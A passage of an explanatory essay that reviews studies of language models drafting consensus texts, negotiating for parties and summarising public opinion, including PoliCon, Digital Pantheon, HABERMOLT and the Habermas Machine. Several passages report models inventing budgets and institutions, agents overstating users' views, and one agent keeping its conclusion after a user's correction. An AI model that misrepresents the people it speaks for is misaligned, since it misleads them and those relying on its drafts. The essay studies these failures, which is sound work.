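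Greedy's success suggests that the judge doesn't apply the guidelines strictly. A pasted position adds no implementation details and isn't written as a resolution, so it should score very badly under them. This leniency makes the rule against rephrasing less harmful than it looks, but it also makes a score of 7 harder to interpret.

Random seat shares help to explain why a one-sided text can do so well. Suppose the program divides the seats between two parties at random, with every split equally likely. A draft that scores 9 with the larger party and 0 with the smaller one passes a simple majority whenever the larger party has at least 56% of the seats, which happens 89% of the time. It passes a two-thirds majority 52% of the time. Gemini's rates for two parties were 88% and 53%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the models' average scores suggest that most drafts offered something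 to both sides. But a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a draft is a good compromise or simply gives the larger party what it wants.

The drop from simple to two-thirds majorities partly reflects where the scores lie. On the utilitarian goal, the parties' average support was between 6.0 and 6.8 for every model. If drafts written for the other goals score similarly, a typical draft is well above the simple-majority threshold of 5 but close to the two-thirds threshold of 6.67, which it passes about half the time. A judge that gave slightly higher scores could raise the two-thirds results a lot without any change in the drafts.

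Votes passed more easily when more parties took part. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their selection method, because the two parties whose votes differ most are the hardest pair to reconcile, and a third or fourth party tends to be less extreme. Averaging also contributes, since one very low score matters less in an average of six than in an average of two.

Rawlsian scores fell instead, from 4.60 to 3.51 for Gemini. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models being more likely to neglect a party when they have more to satisfy. Some of the fall would happen anyway, because the lowest of six imperfect scores tends to be lower than the lowest of two. If all parties liked a draft equally and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 1.90, errors alone would make the minimum about 1.3 points lower with six parties than with two, which is more than the fall for any of the models.

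Results also vary by topic. With six parties, Gemini's drafts won a two-thirds majority on 82% of fisheries issues and 35% of economic ones. Zhang and colleagues think practical industry questions are easier to settle than disputes about policy or rights, and they single out foreign and security policy as especially hard. The difference may also come partly from the positions DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the parties, because where the real parties mostly voted yes, it had to write positions with few objections, which are easy to satisfy.

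Results for individual topics are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. On development issues with four parties and a veto, Gemini's pass rate was 48% in the main test, which used a single draw of seats. When Zhang and colleagues redrew the seats 30 times for each issue, Gemini averaged 59%, and Llama rose from 42% to 52%. Qwen2.5-72B led the main test with 55% but fell behind GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini over the 30 draws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that seat allocation has only a minor effect on the outcome, which may be true of the overall averages but doesn't fit these figures well.

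Much stronger models have replaced all six, the newest of which date from 2025. No one seems to have published PoliCon results for their successors. Larger models and models that reason before answering generally did better in the test, so newer ones would probably score higher, especially on two-thirds majorities. A rerun would also need a better judge, because GPT-4o-mini may not be able to recognise an unusually good compromise. It may also favour texts by GPT-4o, which comes from the same company and had the best or joint-best utilitarian scores in the table.

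### Why passed drafts depend on the largest party

Zhang and colleagues compared the largest party's contribution to each vote total with that of the other parties in the four- and six-party settings. Drafts that passed usually relied on the largest party's votes. The researchers conclude that the models cannot unite smaller parties, and in their abstract they describe the models as prioritising the dominant party's position.

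This is partly because a party's contribution is its seat share multiplied by its support, so a large party contributes a lot even if its support is weak. In the dairy example, the Greens contribute 25 of the 60 percentage points, more than any other party, although only half of them support the draft. The People's Party supports it much more strongly but contributes 18. Someone who looked only at contributions would think the model had favoured the Greens.

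Comparing passed drafts with failed ones doesn't show whether seat counts influenced the model's drafting. The largest party's score affects the total most, so drafts that it happens to score highly are more likely to pass. Passed drafts would therefore show high support from the largest party even if seat counts had no effect on the drafting.

The smaller parties often couldn't have passed a text without the largest one. With scores capped at 9, a party that gives 0 can block a simple majority if it holds more than 44% of the seats, and a two-thirds majority if it holds more than 26%. If every way of dividing the seats is equally likely, the largest of four parties has 52% on average and the largest of six has 41%. It would usually be a mistake for a model to try to unite the smaller parties against the largest one.

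A model that gave the largest party more would be following the prompt's instruction on proportionality as well as doing what the voting rule rewards.

A model may still give large parties more than they need. To test for this, a researcher could give a model the same issue and positions several times, moving the largest seat share from one party to another, and compare each party's support before weighting. If a party's score rose with its seats even when the draft already had enough votes, and another party lost out as a result, that would be evidence of favouritism. To test whether a model can build a coalition, the researcher could keep only cases where the smaller parties could have formed a majority.

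### Why scores follow real party patterns

The program assigns seats at random, so a party's power in the real parliament gives it no advantage in the benchmark. But when Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of the models' drafts by party, parties that usually voted yes in Parliament tended to score higher than those that usually voted no. They call this partisan bias and infer that real-world party preferences somehow influence the models.

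The models could be drawing on prior knowledge of the parties, because the prompt includes the parties' real names. *Llama meets EU* (Chalkidis and Brandl, 2024) found that Llama Chat, an earlier model from the same family as one of the six, had considerable knowledge of the positions of national parties in Europe. A mediator with such knowledge might be better at filling gaps in the positions of well-known parties. It might also reproduce parts of the actual resolution from its training data, in which case the scores would resemble the actual votes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the data but think the effect is small, since the models still perform poorly on the harder goals.

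*Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds that language models translate European Parliament speeches by the majority parties of left and right better than those by outsider parties. PoliCon also used language models for translation when preparing its data. If the outsider parties' speeches were translated less clearly, their positions would be harder for any drafter to satisfy.

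But the pattern could appear even if the drafting were unbiased. Assigning seats at random changes a party's power but not its position. If a party usually voted yes, its positions contain many endorsements and almost no objections, so nearly any sensible draft on the topic will suit it. It is much harder to write a draft that satisfies a party that usually voted no, because its positions express opposition. An impartial model would therefore get high scores from the first party and low scores from the second, as the real Parliament did.

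Zhang and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because the pattern disappeared when the judge scored random resolutions. Their control makes it unlikely that the judge adds points for certain party names, but it is less informative about the parties' positions. If the random resolutions were about other issues, they would match no party's position, so the differences between easy and difficult parties would disappear.

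They also calculate how much each model's scores vary between parties and report that models with lower variance generally perform better. Gemini has the lowest variance, at 2.34, and Llama the highest, at 3.20. The relationship isn't very consistent, since Qwen2.5-32B has a lower variance than GPT-4o but did worse on every goal. Better drafts could also be the cause of the lower variance, because they raise the scores of difficult parties while the easy parties are already near the maximum. The variance would then fall even if the model was never biased.

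Swapping the party names while leaving the positions unchanged would help separate these explanations. If an EFD position scored higher under the People's Party's name, the names would be influencing the drafter or the judge. Having the judge score the same drafts under both sets of names would show which of the two was affected.

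## Drafting with software agents that speak for the parties

PoliCon's parties never respond to the drafter, but in the single negotiating text procedure most of the work comes after the first draft. To simulate that stage, some researchers give each party an *agent*, a language model that speaks for it throughout the talks. The agent states the party's position, objects to drafts and accepts or rejects them, while another model mediates and rewrites the text.

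When software agents speak for the parties, researchers can rerun the same talks as often as they like, changing the drafter or a rule. But each objection is only a model's estimate of what the party would say, so an inaccurate agent can lead the mediator to revise the text to meet a demand that no party has.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) divides simulated mediation into five stages. The system presents the dispute, the parties state their claims, and the mediator proposes a solution. The parties then agree, disagree or suggest alternatives over several turns. In the last stage, the mediator must write a final solution even if the parties have confirmed that they disagree or have run out of rounds. Such a system can therefore produce a finished text that the parties' agents haven't accepted.

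*Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early political example. Two party agents negotiate over single sentences from their election manifestos. In a sample exchange, the agent for Ireland's Fine Gael refuses a sentence from the Labour Party and then supports a reworded version. The aim is to predict which sentences get into the coalition agreement. For the correct answers, the researchers had GPT-4 compare manifestos from six countries with the real agreements. Of Fine Gael's 1,500 sentences in 2011, GPT-4 found 332 in the agreement, 710 partly there and 458 missing. These labels show how much of its manifesto a party got through, but not where each clause of the agreement came from.

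### Three Flemish parties and a partisan drafter

*Digital Pantheon* starts from the clauses instead. It simulates the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The agents represent the three parties that formed the government: the Flemish nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. They negotiate on 22 policy topics taken from the real coalition agreement.

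Developers train chat models to be neutral and agreeable, which makes them poor partisans. Researchers at Ghent University therefore trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 27B for each party. A program split each party's manifesto into passages. From each passage, Gemma wrote at least one question a citizen might ask, an answer in the party's voice, and a rival answer that argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a side. Fine-tuning on the party's answers taught the model to write "we will" instead of "the party proposes".

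This wasn't enough, because under pressure a fine-tuned model tends to go back to neutral explanation. The researchers added *direct preference optimisation*, which trains on both answers at once. If *y*₁ is the party's answer and *y*₂ the rival one, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)) − log(π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂))]).

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability before this stage of training. The researchers set β, which controls how far the model can move from its starting point, to 0.1. The loss falls as the party's answer gains probability relative to the rival answer.

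During the talks, each agent also searches its party's manifesto before it speaks. The program puts up to five relevant passages into the prompt as limits on what the agent may concede. These passages contain what the party promised voters, but a manifesto rarely shows what a party would settle for.

On each topic, the agents present their standpoints, including their red lines, and a *formateur* (the Belgian title for the politician who leads the formation of a government) drafts an interim agreement. The formateur refines the draft over four rounds. The researchers chose four because further rounds had added little in early runs. The formateur also judges whether the parties have reached a balanced consensus, so the party agents have no final vote on the text.

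The formateur is the N-VA's own trained model with a prompt to act as a neutral broker. This follows the convention that the largest party leads the talks, but the drafter has therefore been trained on one party's manifesto. In initial tests, the researchers also tried an untrained Gemma model as formateur and observed that it favoured moderate parties, even though its prompt included each party's Banzhaf index. This index measures how often a party's votes turn a losing combination of parties into a winning one. They report that the N-VA model preserved the leverage that the indices implied.

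They give no figures for these tests, so it's hard to know how strong the effect was. The untrained drafter may also not have been wrong. The three parties held 70 of the 124 seats, and even the smallest, Open Vld, had 16, so any of them could have ended the majority by leaving. The N-VA was more powerful mainly because it had more possible partners outside this coalition. In PoliCon, where untrained models also do the drafting, the texts that passed usually relied on the largest party, so untrained drafters don't necessarily lean the same way.

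### Where each clause came from

To trace the clauses, another model, Qwen3.6 27B, read the manifesto passages that the agents had retrieved, the agents' opening standpoints and the final agreement. For every policy measure in the agreement, it named the party behind it, looked for the measure in the passages and standpoints, explained its reasoning and assigned one of five classes. Three runs of the simulation produced 2,629 labelled measures. Qwen also checked each measure against the coalition agreement that the real parties adopted in 2019.

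| Class | How the clause got into the text | Share of clauses | In the real agreement: fully / partly / not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept intact ("direct") | From a manifesto, unchanged | 43.7% | 13.9 / 38.9 / 47.2% |
| Weakened ("diluted") | From a manifesto, in a milder form | 13.7% | 4.5 / 42.3 / 53.2% |
| Merged ("synthesized") | Combines competing manifesto passages | 13.7% | 14.2 / 44.7 / 41.1% |
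| Set-up artefact | In an agent's opening standpoint but in no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6 / 35.2 / 59.2% |
| No source ("orphan") | In neither a manifesto nor a standpoint | 22.1% | 4.0 / 20.7 / 75.4% |

A guarantee against "forced school mergers", for example, comes word for word from the N-VA's manifesto, while a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education has no source. For weakened clauses, comparing the manifesto with the agent's opening standpoint also shows when the agent conceded. If the standpoint is already milder than the manifesto, the agent conceded something before the talks began; otherwise, it made the concession during the talks.

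In total, 28.9% of the clauses have no basis in any manifesto, although both the agents and the drafter were trained on the manifestos and had passages from them in their prompts. Most of the drafted clauses that do not appear in the real agreement contain made-up budgets, percentages, deadlines or institutions. PoliCon's judge is instructed to reward implementation details, so the same inventions might have raised a draft's score there.

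Some clauses without a source may still be useful, like driver education in the speed-limit example, but the classes don't separate such ideas from fabricated numbers. Some may also have a source that was missing from Qwen's input. The agents were trained on the manifestos, so they could reproduce a promise that the search had failed to retrieve.

Clause lineage can reveal weakening and invention but little about omission, because it covers only the final text. If the drafter dropped a party's ten most important demands, no clause's label would show it. The labels of Moghimifar and colleagues would, because they record which of the manifesto's sentences are missing. Applying both methods to the same text would cover all three ways of being unfaithful to a party.

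All of these percentages depend on Qwen's labels. The researchers had it label each run twice, and the overall proportions barely changed, but a model can make the same mistake both times. No human experts checked a sample of the labels; the researchers leave that for future work. Weakened clauses seem especially hard to tell apart from merged ones, since combining two demands usually weakens both.

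### Which party shaped the agreement

The researchers turn the labels into an influence score. A party gets three points for each clause kept intact, two for each weakened clause and one for each merged clause it contributed to. Clauses in the other two classes score zero, so an agent can't gain influence by making things up.

| Party | Share of influence | Share of the coalition's seats |
|---|---|---|
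| N-VA | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| CD&V | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Open Vld | 28.2% | 22.9% |

The parties ranked in the same order in all three runs. About three quarters of the N-VA's score came from clauses kept intact, while Open Vld relied more on merged ones. Weighting merged clauses more heavily would therefore narrow the gap between the two parties. A clause on animal welfare also counts as much as one on education, so a party could come first by winning many minor points.

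A model trained on the N-VA's manifesto also wrote the agreement, which may explain part of the N-VA's lead. One could test this by having the CD&V's model draft the same agreement from the same standpoints. If the N-VA still came first, the choice of drafter would explain less of its lead. The researchers mention using other formateurs as a possible extension.

Of the simulated clauses, 9.9% were fully present in the real agreement, 35.9% were partly present and 54.2% were absent. Education had the highest share fully present, at 23.2%, compared with 1.1% for finance and budget. Clauses with a manifesto source matched the real agreement more often than those without one, as the first table shows. The researchers conclude that a clause's lineage can help identify whether it is unreliable before any real agreement exists.

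This is plausible, but the comparison is a weaker test of the negotiation than it looks. The real parties negotiated from the same manifestos, so a clause copied from a manifesto had a good chance of matching the real agreement regardless of what happened in the simulated talks. A useful baseline would be the proportion of randomly chosen manifesto promises that appear in the real agreement. Without it, the finding that 45.8% of clauses matched at least partly doesn't show that four rounds of talks achieved anything. Gemma 3 also dates from 2025, so its training data may have included the 2019 agreement.

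The grades also don't distinguish some of the worst errors from harmless additions. One simulated clause would strengthen Unia, Belgium's equality body, whereas the real agreement went in the opposite direction. The clause counts as absent, as would a harmless proposal that the real parties never discussed. The results also come from one election in one region, with only one real agreement for comparison.

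### Agents for individual lawmakers

*Digital Pantheon* treats each party as having one set of views. A study in the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* looks at disagreement within parties. It uses agents to represent 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties and tests whether a mediator can write a party statement that covers more of the views of the party's lawmakers than its own press release does.

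Each agent draws on one lawmaker's record from 2003 to 2023. A model organised the speeches, votes and documents into a *knowledge graph*, which links each policy to the people it affects, the documents that mention it and the lawmaker's vote on it. The test uses twelve later proposals that went to a popular vote. For each proposal, the agent retrieves the most similar policies that the lawmaker voted for, voted against or abstained on, and writes a position with reasons. The agent also receives the lawmaker's real vote on the proposal, so it can get the reasons wrong but not the side.

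The mediator reads the positions in random order and writes four candidate statements of at most 200 tokens each. Each agent lists what each candidate gets right, leaves out and distorts, then gives a one-sentence verdict on it. The program adopts the candidate with the highest average rating and returns it to the mediator with the agents' feedback. The process ends after five rounds. The agents' positions stay fixed throughout.

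Models that have to rate something from 1 to 5 tend to choose the middle of the scale. The program therefore works out the rating from the verdict, by comparing its embedding with those of five reference sentences that range from strong disagreement to strong agreement. If *s*ₖ is the similarity to sentence *k* and *s*_min the lowest of the five similarities, the rating is

*r* = Σ *k*(*s*ₖ − *s*_min) / Σ (*s*ₖ − *s*_min).

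For instance, similarities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.70 give a rating of 4.0. The embeddings may not separate the reference sentences well, since two of them, "I would probably agree with this" and "I probably wouldn't agree with this", use almost the same words.

To measure coverage, the researchers group each party's lawmakers into factions by their past votes. A statement covers a faction if its members' agents give an average rating of at least 3.75. Coverage is the share of factions covered, so a faction of two counts as much as a faction of ten. The researchers take 3.75 to mean that a faction is mostly represented, but the reference sentences are about agreement, so the measure mixes how faithfully a statement represents a faction with how much the faction endorses it.

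The same agents also rated the parties' press releases. The next table shows the number of proposals on which the mediator's statements had clearly higher coverage than the press releases after five rounds. As a check, the researchers had a model rate the press releases again, based on what the lawmakers had said about the proposals in parliament. The last column shows how closely the two sets of press-release ratings agree.

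| Party | Mediator ahead, agents' ratings | Mediator ahead, press releases rated from speeches | Correlation between the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP (liberals) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party (right-wing) | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not reported |

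The mediator did well for most parties, but the result for the Centre is hard to trust because its agents' ratings had little to do with what the lawmakers said. The FDP's advantage mostly disappeared in the check. The researchers suggest that conservative views may be more varied, or that right-wing speakers more often describe the situation than demand a policy, which would make their position harder to extract. They also don't rule out bias in the models' training data.

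The comparison also favours the mediator because it had four rounds of feedback from the agents that scored it, whereas the press officers had none. Press releases also have other purposes, such as persuading voters and showing unity. For example, the Centre's press release and the mediator's statement both oppose a proposed climate fund because of its cost. The press release gives figures of up to 9.5 billion francs a year, while the mediator's statement gives none and adds concerns about the cantons, local authorities and centralisation. More factions may find their concerns in a text like that, but voters can't tell from it that the party's lawmakers disagree. The researchers recommend that future statements list the points of disagreement.

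They also tried removing the mediator and letting each lawmaker's agent propose a statement. Coverage was lower for all three parties they tested this way, which is some evidence that a separate drafter helps. First giving each faction its own mediator improved coverage for the Greens and the Centre but not for the other parties tested.

### Whether an agent can stand in for a person

A party can't easily confirm that an agent has represented it well, since its members may not agree on what it wants. If the agent represents a single person, one can at least compare its objections with that person's own. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with data from the Habermas Machine.

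An agent can be considered a good representative if the process produces an equally good outcome for the participants when the agent takes a person's place. Requiring the agent to copy the person's exact words would be too strict, because much of the wording makes no difference to the result. Let ω be the final text with the real person, ω′ the final text with the agent, and *Q* a measure of how much the participants value a text. The agent's error is then the largest difference between the expected values of *Q*(ω) and *Q*(ω′) over any choice of mediator and *Q*.

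Jarrett and colleagues trained two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critique that a participant in a discussion would have written of a draft. Their data covers 1,662 discussions with 2,290 participants. The model received the draft, the participant's opinion on the question, and the same person's opinions and critiques on other questions. Those other opinions and critiques helped far more than demographic details such as age, region and party. The tests used people and questions that were not in the training data.

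The researchers then replaced either one participant's critique or the whole group's with ones written by models, and the mediator revised the draft. A reward model predicted how much the participants would agree with the result. Critiques from untrained models significantly lowered the predicted agreement, while critiques from the trained models lowered it little or not at all.

For a second measure, PaLM 2, a large Google model, compared the revised statements with those based on the real critiques. When only one critique was replaced, even the weakest untrained model came within 13% of the best possible score. When all were replaced, the gap grew to 30%. Jarrett and colleagues think the gap was smaller with one replacement because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques.

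Judging representatives by outcomes is a problem when the mediator ignores unusual objections. A person with such an objection gets the same text whether their agent repeats it, garbles it or writes nothing, so all three would count as representing the person equally well. The definition guards against this by considering the least favourable mediator, but the experiment used only one mediator.

An agent's critique can leave out a concern that its party raised. One participant accepted a tax on wealth but warned that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. Of two models trained on the same data, the larger made the same point, while the smaller wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well". A mediator reading the smaller model's critique would have seen no reason to change the draft.

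No participants checked whether these critiques accurately represented their views. Jarrett and colleagues call for such a check, and they intend the agents to be used in simulations, not to replace people in real decisions.

### What happened when people delegated

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents take part in debates on behalf of real users. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a free-text profile. It checks for new debates on a schedule and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. It writes an opinion, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method picks the winner. The agents therefore draft the statements as well as vote on them, without a central mediator. By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions.

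The agents' opinions were rather alike. Within a debate, opinions written from the stored profile had an average cosine similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747. Longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive either. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own views on a topic fill in where information about the user is missing. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the users who completed one may have had more distinctive views to begin with.

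Low and colleagues also used ten of the site's debates to compare its method with nine other ways of producing a statement. Two judge models estimated how often an agent's user would prefer each statement to one from a single plain prompt. They also scored each statement from 1 to 5 on how specific a plan it contained.

| Method | Preferred to the plain prompt (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) | Specificity (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) |
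|---|---|---|
| The site's own method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| A single prompt asking for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

They conclude that there is a trade-off, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline will put some people off. GPT's figures strongly support this, but with Claude as the judge, the specific statements scored almost as high as the site's own on representativeness and much higher on concreteness. The size of the trade-off thus depends heavily on which model is the judge, and both models worked from the agents' profiles and opinions without asking the users.

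Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked.

Low and colleagues recorded 15 requests in which users told their agent what to change. A reminder email prompted about half of them. Several users wanted to tone down claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others wanted the agent to mention a second option alongside the one it had chosen, or to write more simply. The site's instructions may have caused the first two problems, since they forbid hedging and presenting both sides. A mediator that reads an opinion written this way will underestimate the person's willingness to compromise.

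Correcting an agent can also fail. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent rewrote the argument to acknowledge that failure but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction to the profile affects only future opinions. The old ones remain in every debate the agent has already joined, and the user would have to find and change them one at a time.

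## How people judge drafts written from their own opinions

In the Habermas Machine trials, participants judged drafts written from their own opinions. Each group discussed three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. Tessler and colleagues took the questions from a pool of about 5,500 written by a language model, after removing those likely to provoke offensive comments. The machine used simulated votes to choose which drafts to show participants, but the researchers measured its performance by the participants' own ratings and rankings. Participants rated how strongly they endorsed each draft and, separately, how good its argument was regardless of their own opinion.

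### The contest with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one random member of each group the mediator. The mediators got some training in writing group statements and could raise their pay by about half through bonuses for statements their group preferred. For each question, the other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

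The 5,734 participants cited in the paper's abstract are the total for the whole project. The contest with human mediators had only 439 participants, including the mediators.

The machine's statements also got higher ratings for endorsement and quality. Length may explain some of this lead, since it affected the ratings and the machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators'. The machine still led on endorsement after the researchers controlled for length.

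Another 155 people from outside the groups rated the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's advantage therefore seems to lie more in endorsement and clear writing than in faithfulness to the opinions behind the statements.

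The human mediators weren't very strong competition. They were ordinary participants who couldn't ask anyone questions, spent several minutes on each statement and wrote only one draft, while the machine wrote 16 and kept the one its reward model predicted the group would like best. Neither side got a critique round, where a professional using a single negotiating text would do most of their work. The contest tested who could write the better first draft from a handful of paragraphs, and the amateurs still won more than 40% of the time.

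The machine was also handicapped by running on a language model from 2022. Current models write much better and would probably win by more under the same conditions. The trial can't show how these models would compare with experienced mediators who could talk to the parties.

### Critiques and changes of mind

In three other experiments, participants chose between the winning first draft and the version the machine wrote after receiving their critiques. They preferred the revised version 64 to 68% of the time. People may like a second draft because they have put more effort into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a test with 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques and then judged new statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The statements that used the critiques ranked higher, so effort can't explain the whole preference.

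The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Before and after the session, they asked participants whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high", then calculated the gap between the larger and smaller sides' shares. If four of five members agree and one disagrees, the gap is 80 − 20 = 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups grew from 22.8% to 38.6%.

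Reading other people's opinions doesn't seem to be enough to produce this change. Another 372 people rated each other's opinions without seeing any joint statement, and their groups were as divided afterwards as before. Groups also moved closer together on questions where they had preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that a good joint text can bring people closer together whether a person or a machine writes it.

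When asked directly, participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of cases and a move towards the group in 30.1%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Together, these figures imply that in at least a quarter of cases, someone whose view had not changed still chose the group statement. Perhaps it put their view better than they had, or included points they agreed with but hadn't thought of. They may also have chosen it because that seemed cooperative.

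### A representative sample

Most participants came from an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. To check the results on a broader group, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people for the researchers who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Endorsement was about as high as in the other experiments, and groups again became less divided.

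All the groups discussed the same nine questions, which made it possible to see whether they moved in the same direction. On five questions they did:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
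| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two than for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the rise could be due to chance.

Participants did not hear from experts first, as they would have in a real citizens' assembly. There was also no comparison group that answered the same questions without the machine, so some people may have changed their minds simply because they had spent a quarter of an hour thinking about prisons.

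To test whether the model had pushed people in a particular direction, Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned further towards "yes" also moved further towards "yes". They found no significant link. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test relies on differences between groups. If the model put the same persuasive argument into every group's statement, all the groups might move together and the test would not detect it.

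### How much weight the minority got

A mediator can raise average endorsement by pleasing the majority and ignoring everyone else. To find out whether the machine did this, the researchers measured where each opinion and each group statement stood between yes and no. They computed embeddings for all the texts, and also for a plain yes and a plain no to the question. The line between those two points serves as a scale. If e(*x*) is the embedding of text *x*, its position is

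*p*(*x*) = (e(*x*) − e(no)) · (e(yes) − e(no)) / ‖e(yes) − e(no)‖².

On this scale the plain no is at 0 and the plain yes at 1. The researchers then modelled the position of a group statement as a weighted average of the members' positions,

*p*(statement) ≈ *v*₁*p*₁ + *v*₂*p*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The minority's weight is the sum of *v* for the members on the less popular side of the question.

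On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. Its weight was 0.29 in the first drafts, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised drafts. Tessler and colleagues think the first draft appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and the machine then moves the text towards the minority's views.

The shift is real but small. Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on the scale and the minority's average 0.2. Giving the minority a weight of 0.29 puts the statement at about 0.63, and raising that weight to 0.36 puts it at about 0.58, which is still closer to the majority's average.

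The scale measures which way a text leans, not how faithful it is. The earlier sentence about an airport that "serves the economy and respects its neighbours" takes no side on night flights, so it might land at 0.5. With the same averages of 0.8 and 0.2, that score would give the minority a measured weight of 50%, although the sentence contains nothing the minority asked for. A machine could therefore raise the minority's measured weight by making its revised drafts vaguer. The positions are also only a rough guide to what people think, since their correlation with participants' own ratings of the issue was 0.64, which accounts for about 41% of the variation.

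People's views tended to move toward the majority, in the opposite direction from the text. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%. If people had switched sides at random, the minority would have gained more often, because the majority has more members to lose. Minority members who see some of their points in the text may find the rest easier to accept. The researchers found no link between these shifts and seeing many statements on the majority's side.

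### Unusual opinions among a thousand

It is easy to include everyone in a small group, since a paragraph has room for five people's points. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines how models summarise up to 1,000 opinions for policymakers. The models didn't have to find anything that people would jointly accept, but a mediator for a large group would have to condense opinions in much the same way.

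The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Then 4,500 other people each wrote an opinion of their own on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

- how well it represented their opinion
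- how informative it was
- how neutral it was
- how suitable it was for making policy

These raters hadn't contributed to the summaries they read, so they could say whether a summary happened to cover their view, but not whether a model had used or ignored what they wrote. To get closer to measuring this, the researchers trained a small judge model on the ratings and used it to compare summaries with the opinions that had gone into them. Its scores correlated with human judgements at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same test. Two people with similar opinions can rate the same summary differently, so no judge could reach a correlation very close to 1.

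The judge scored 18 models, and their overall scores differed modestly, from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had widened the rating scale to fit in other data, so these scores correspond to about 3.4 and 4.0 out of 5. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100 opinions.

For the study of minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One asked about tariff policy and the other about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways:

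1. *By self-report.* Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who answered yes counted as the minority.
2. *By unusual content.* A program turned the opinions into embeddings and grouped them by stance or topic. Within each group it looked for opinions with few close neighbours and marked the most isolated tenth.

Minority opinions scored lower on representation under both definitions. When minorities were defined by self-reports, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When they were defined by unusual content, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. On the five-point scale, these gaps range from less than a fifth of a point to almost two thirds of a point. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minorities doesn't explain the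 larger gaps.

The two definitions of a minority identified mostly different people. Of those who met at least one definition, fewer than 10% met both. Two randomly chosen groups, each a tenth of the population, would overlap by about 5% on this measure, so feeling unusual is a poor predictor of having an unusual opinion. One person who felt in the minority had written that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, which many others also thought. Another person, who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, gave one of the unusual opinions but didn't feel in the minority at all.

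Leaving out the kombucha is probably right in a summary for policymakers. It is less obvious that a summary should drop another unusual opinion, that tariffs help restart conversations about race.

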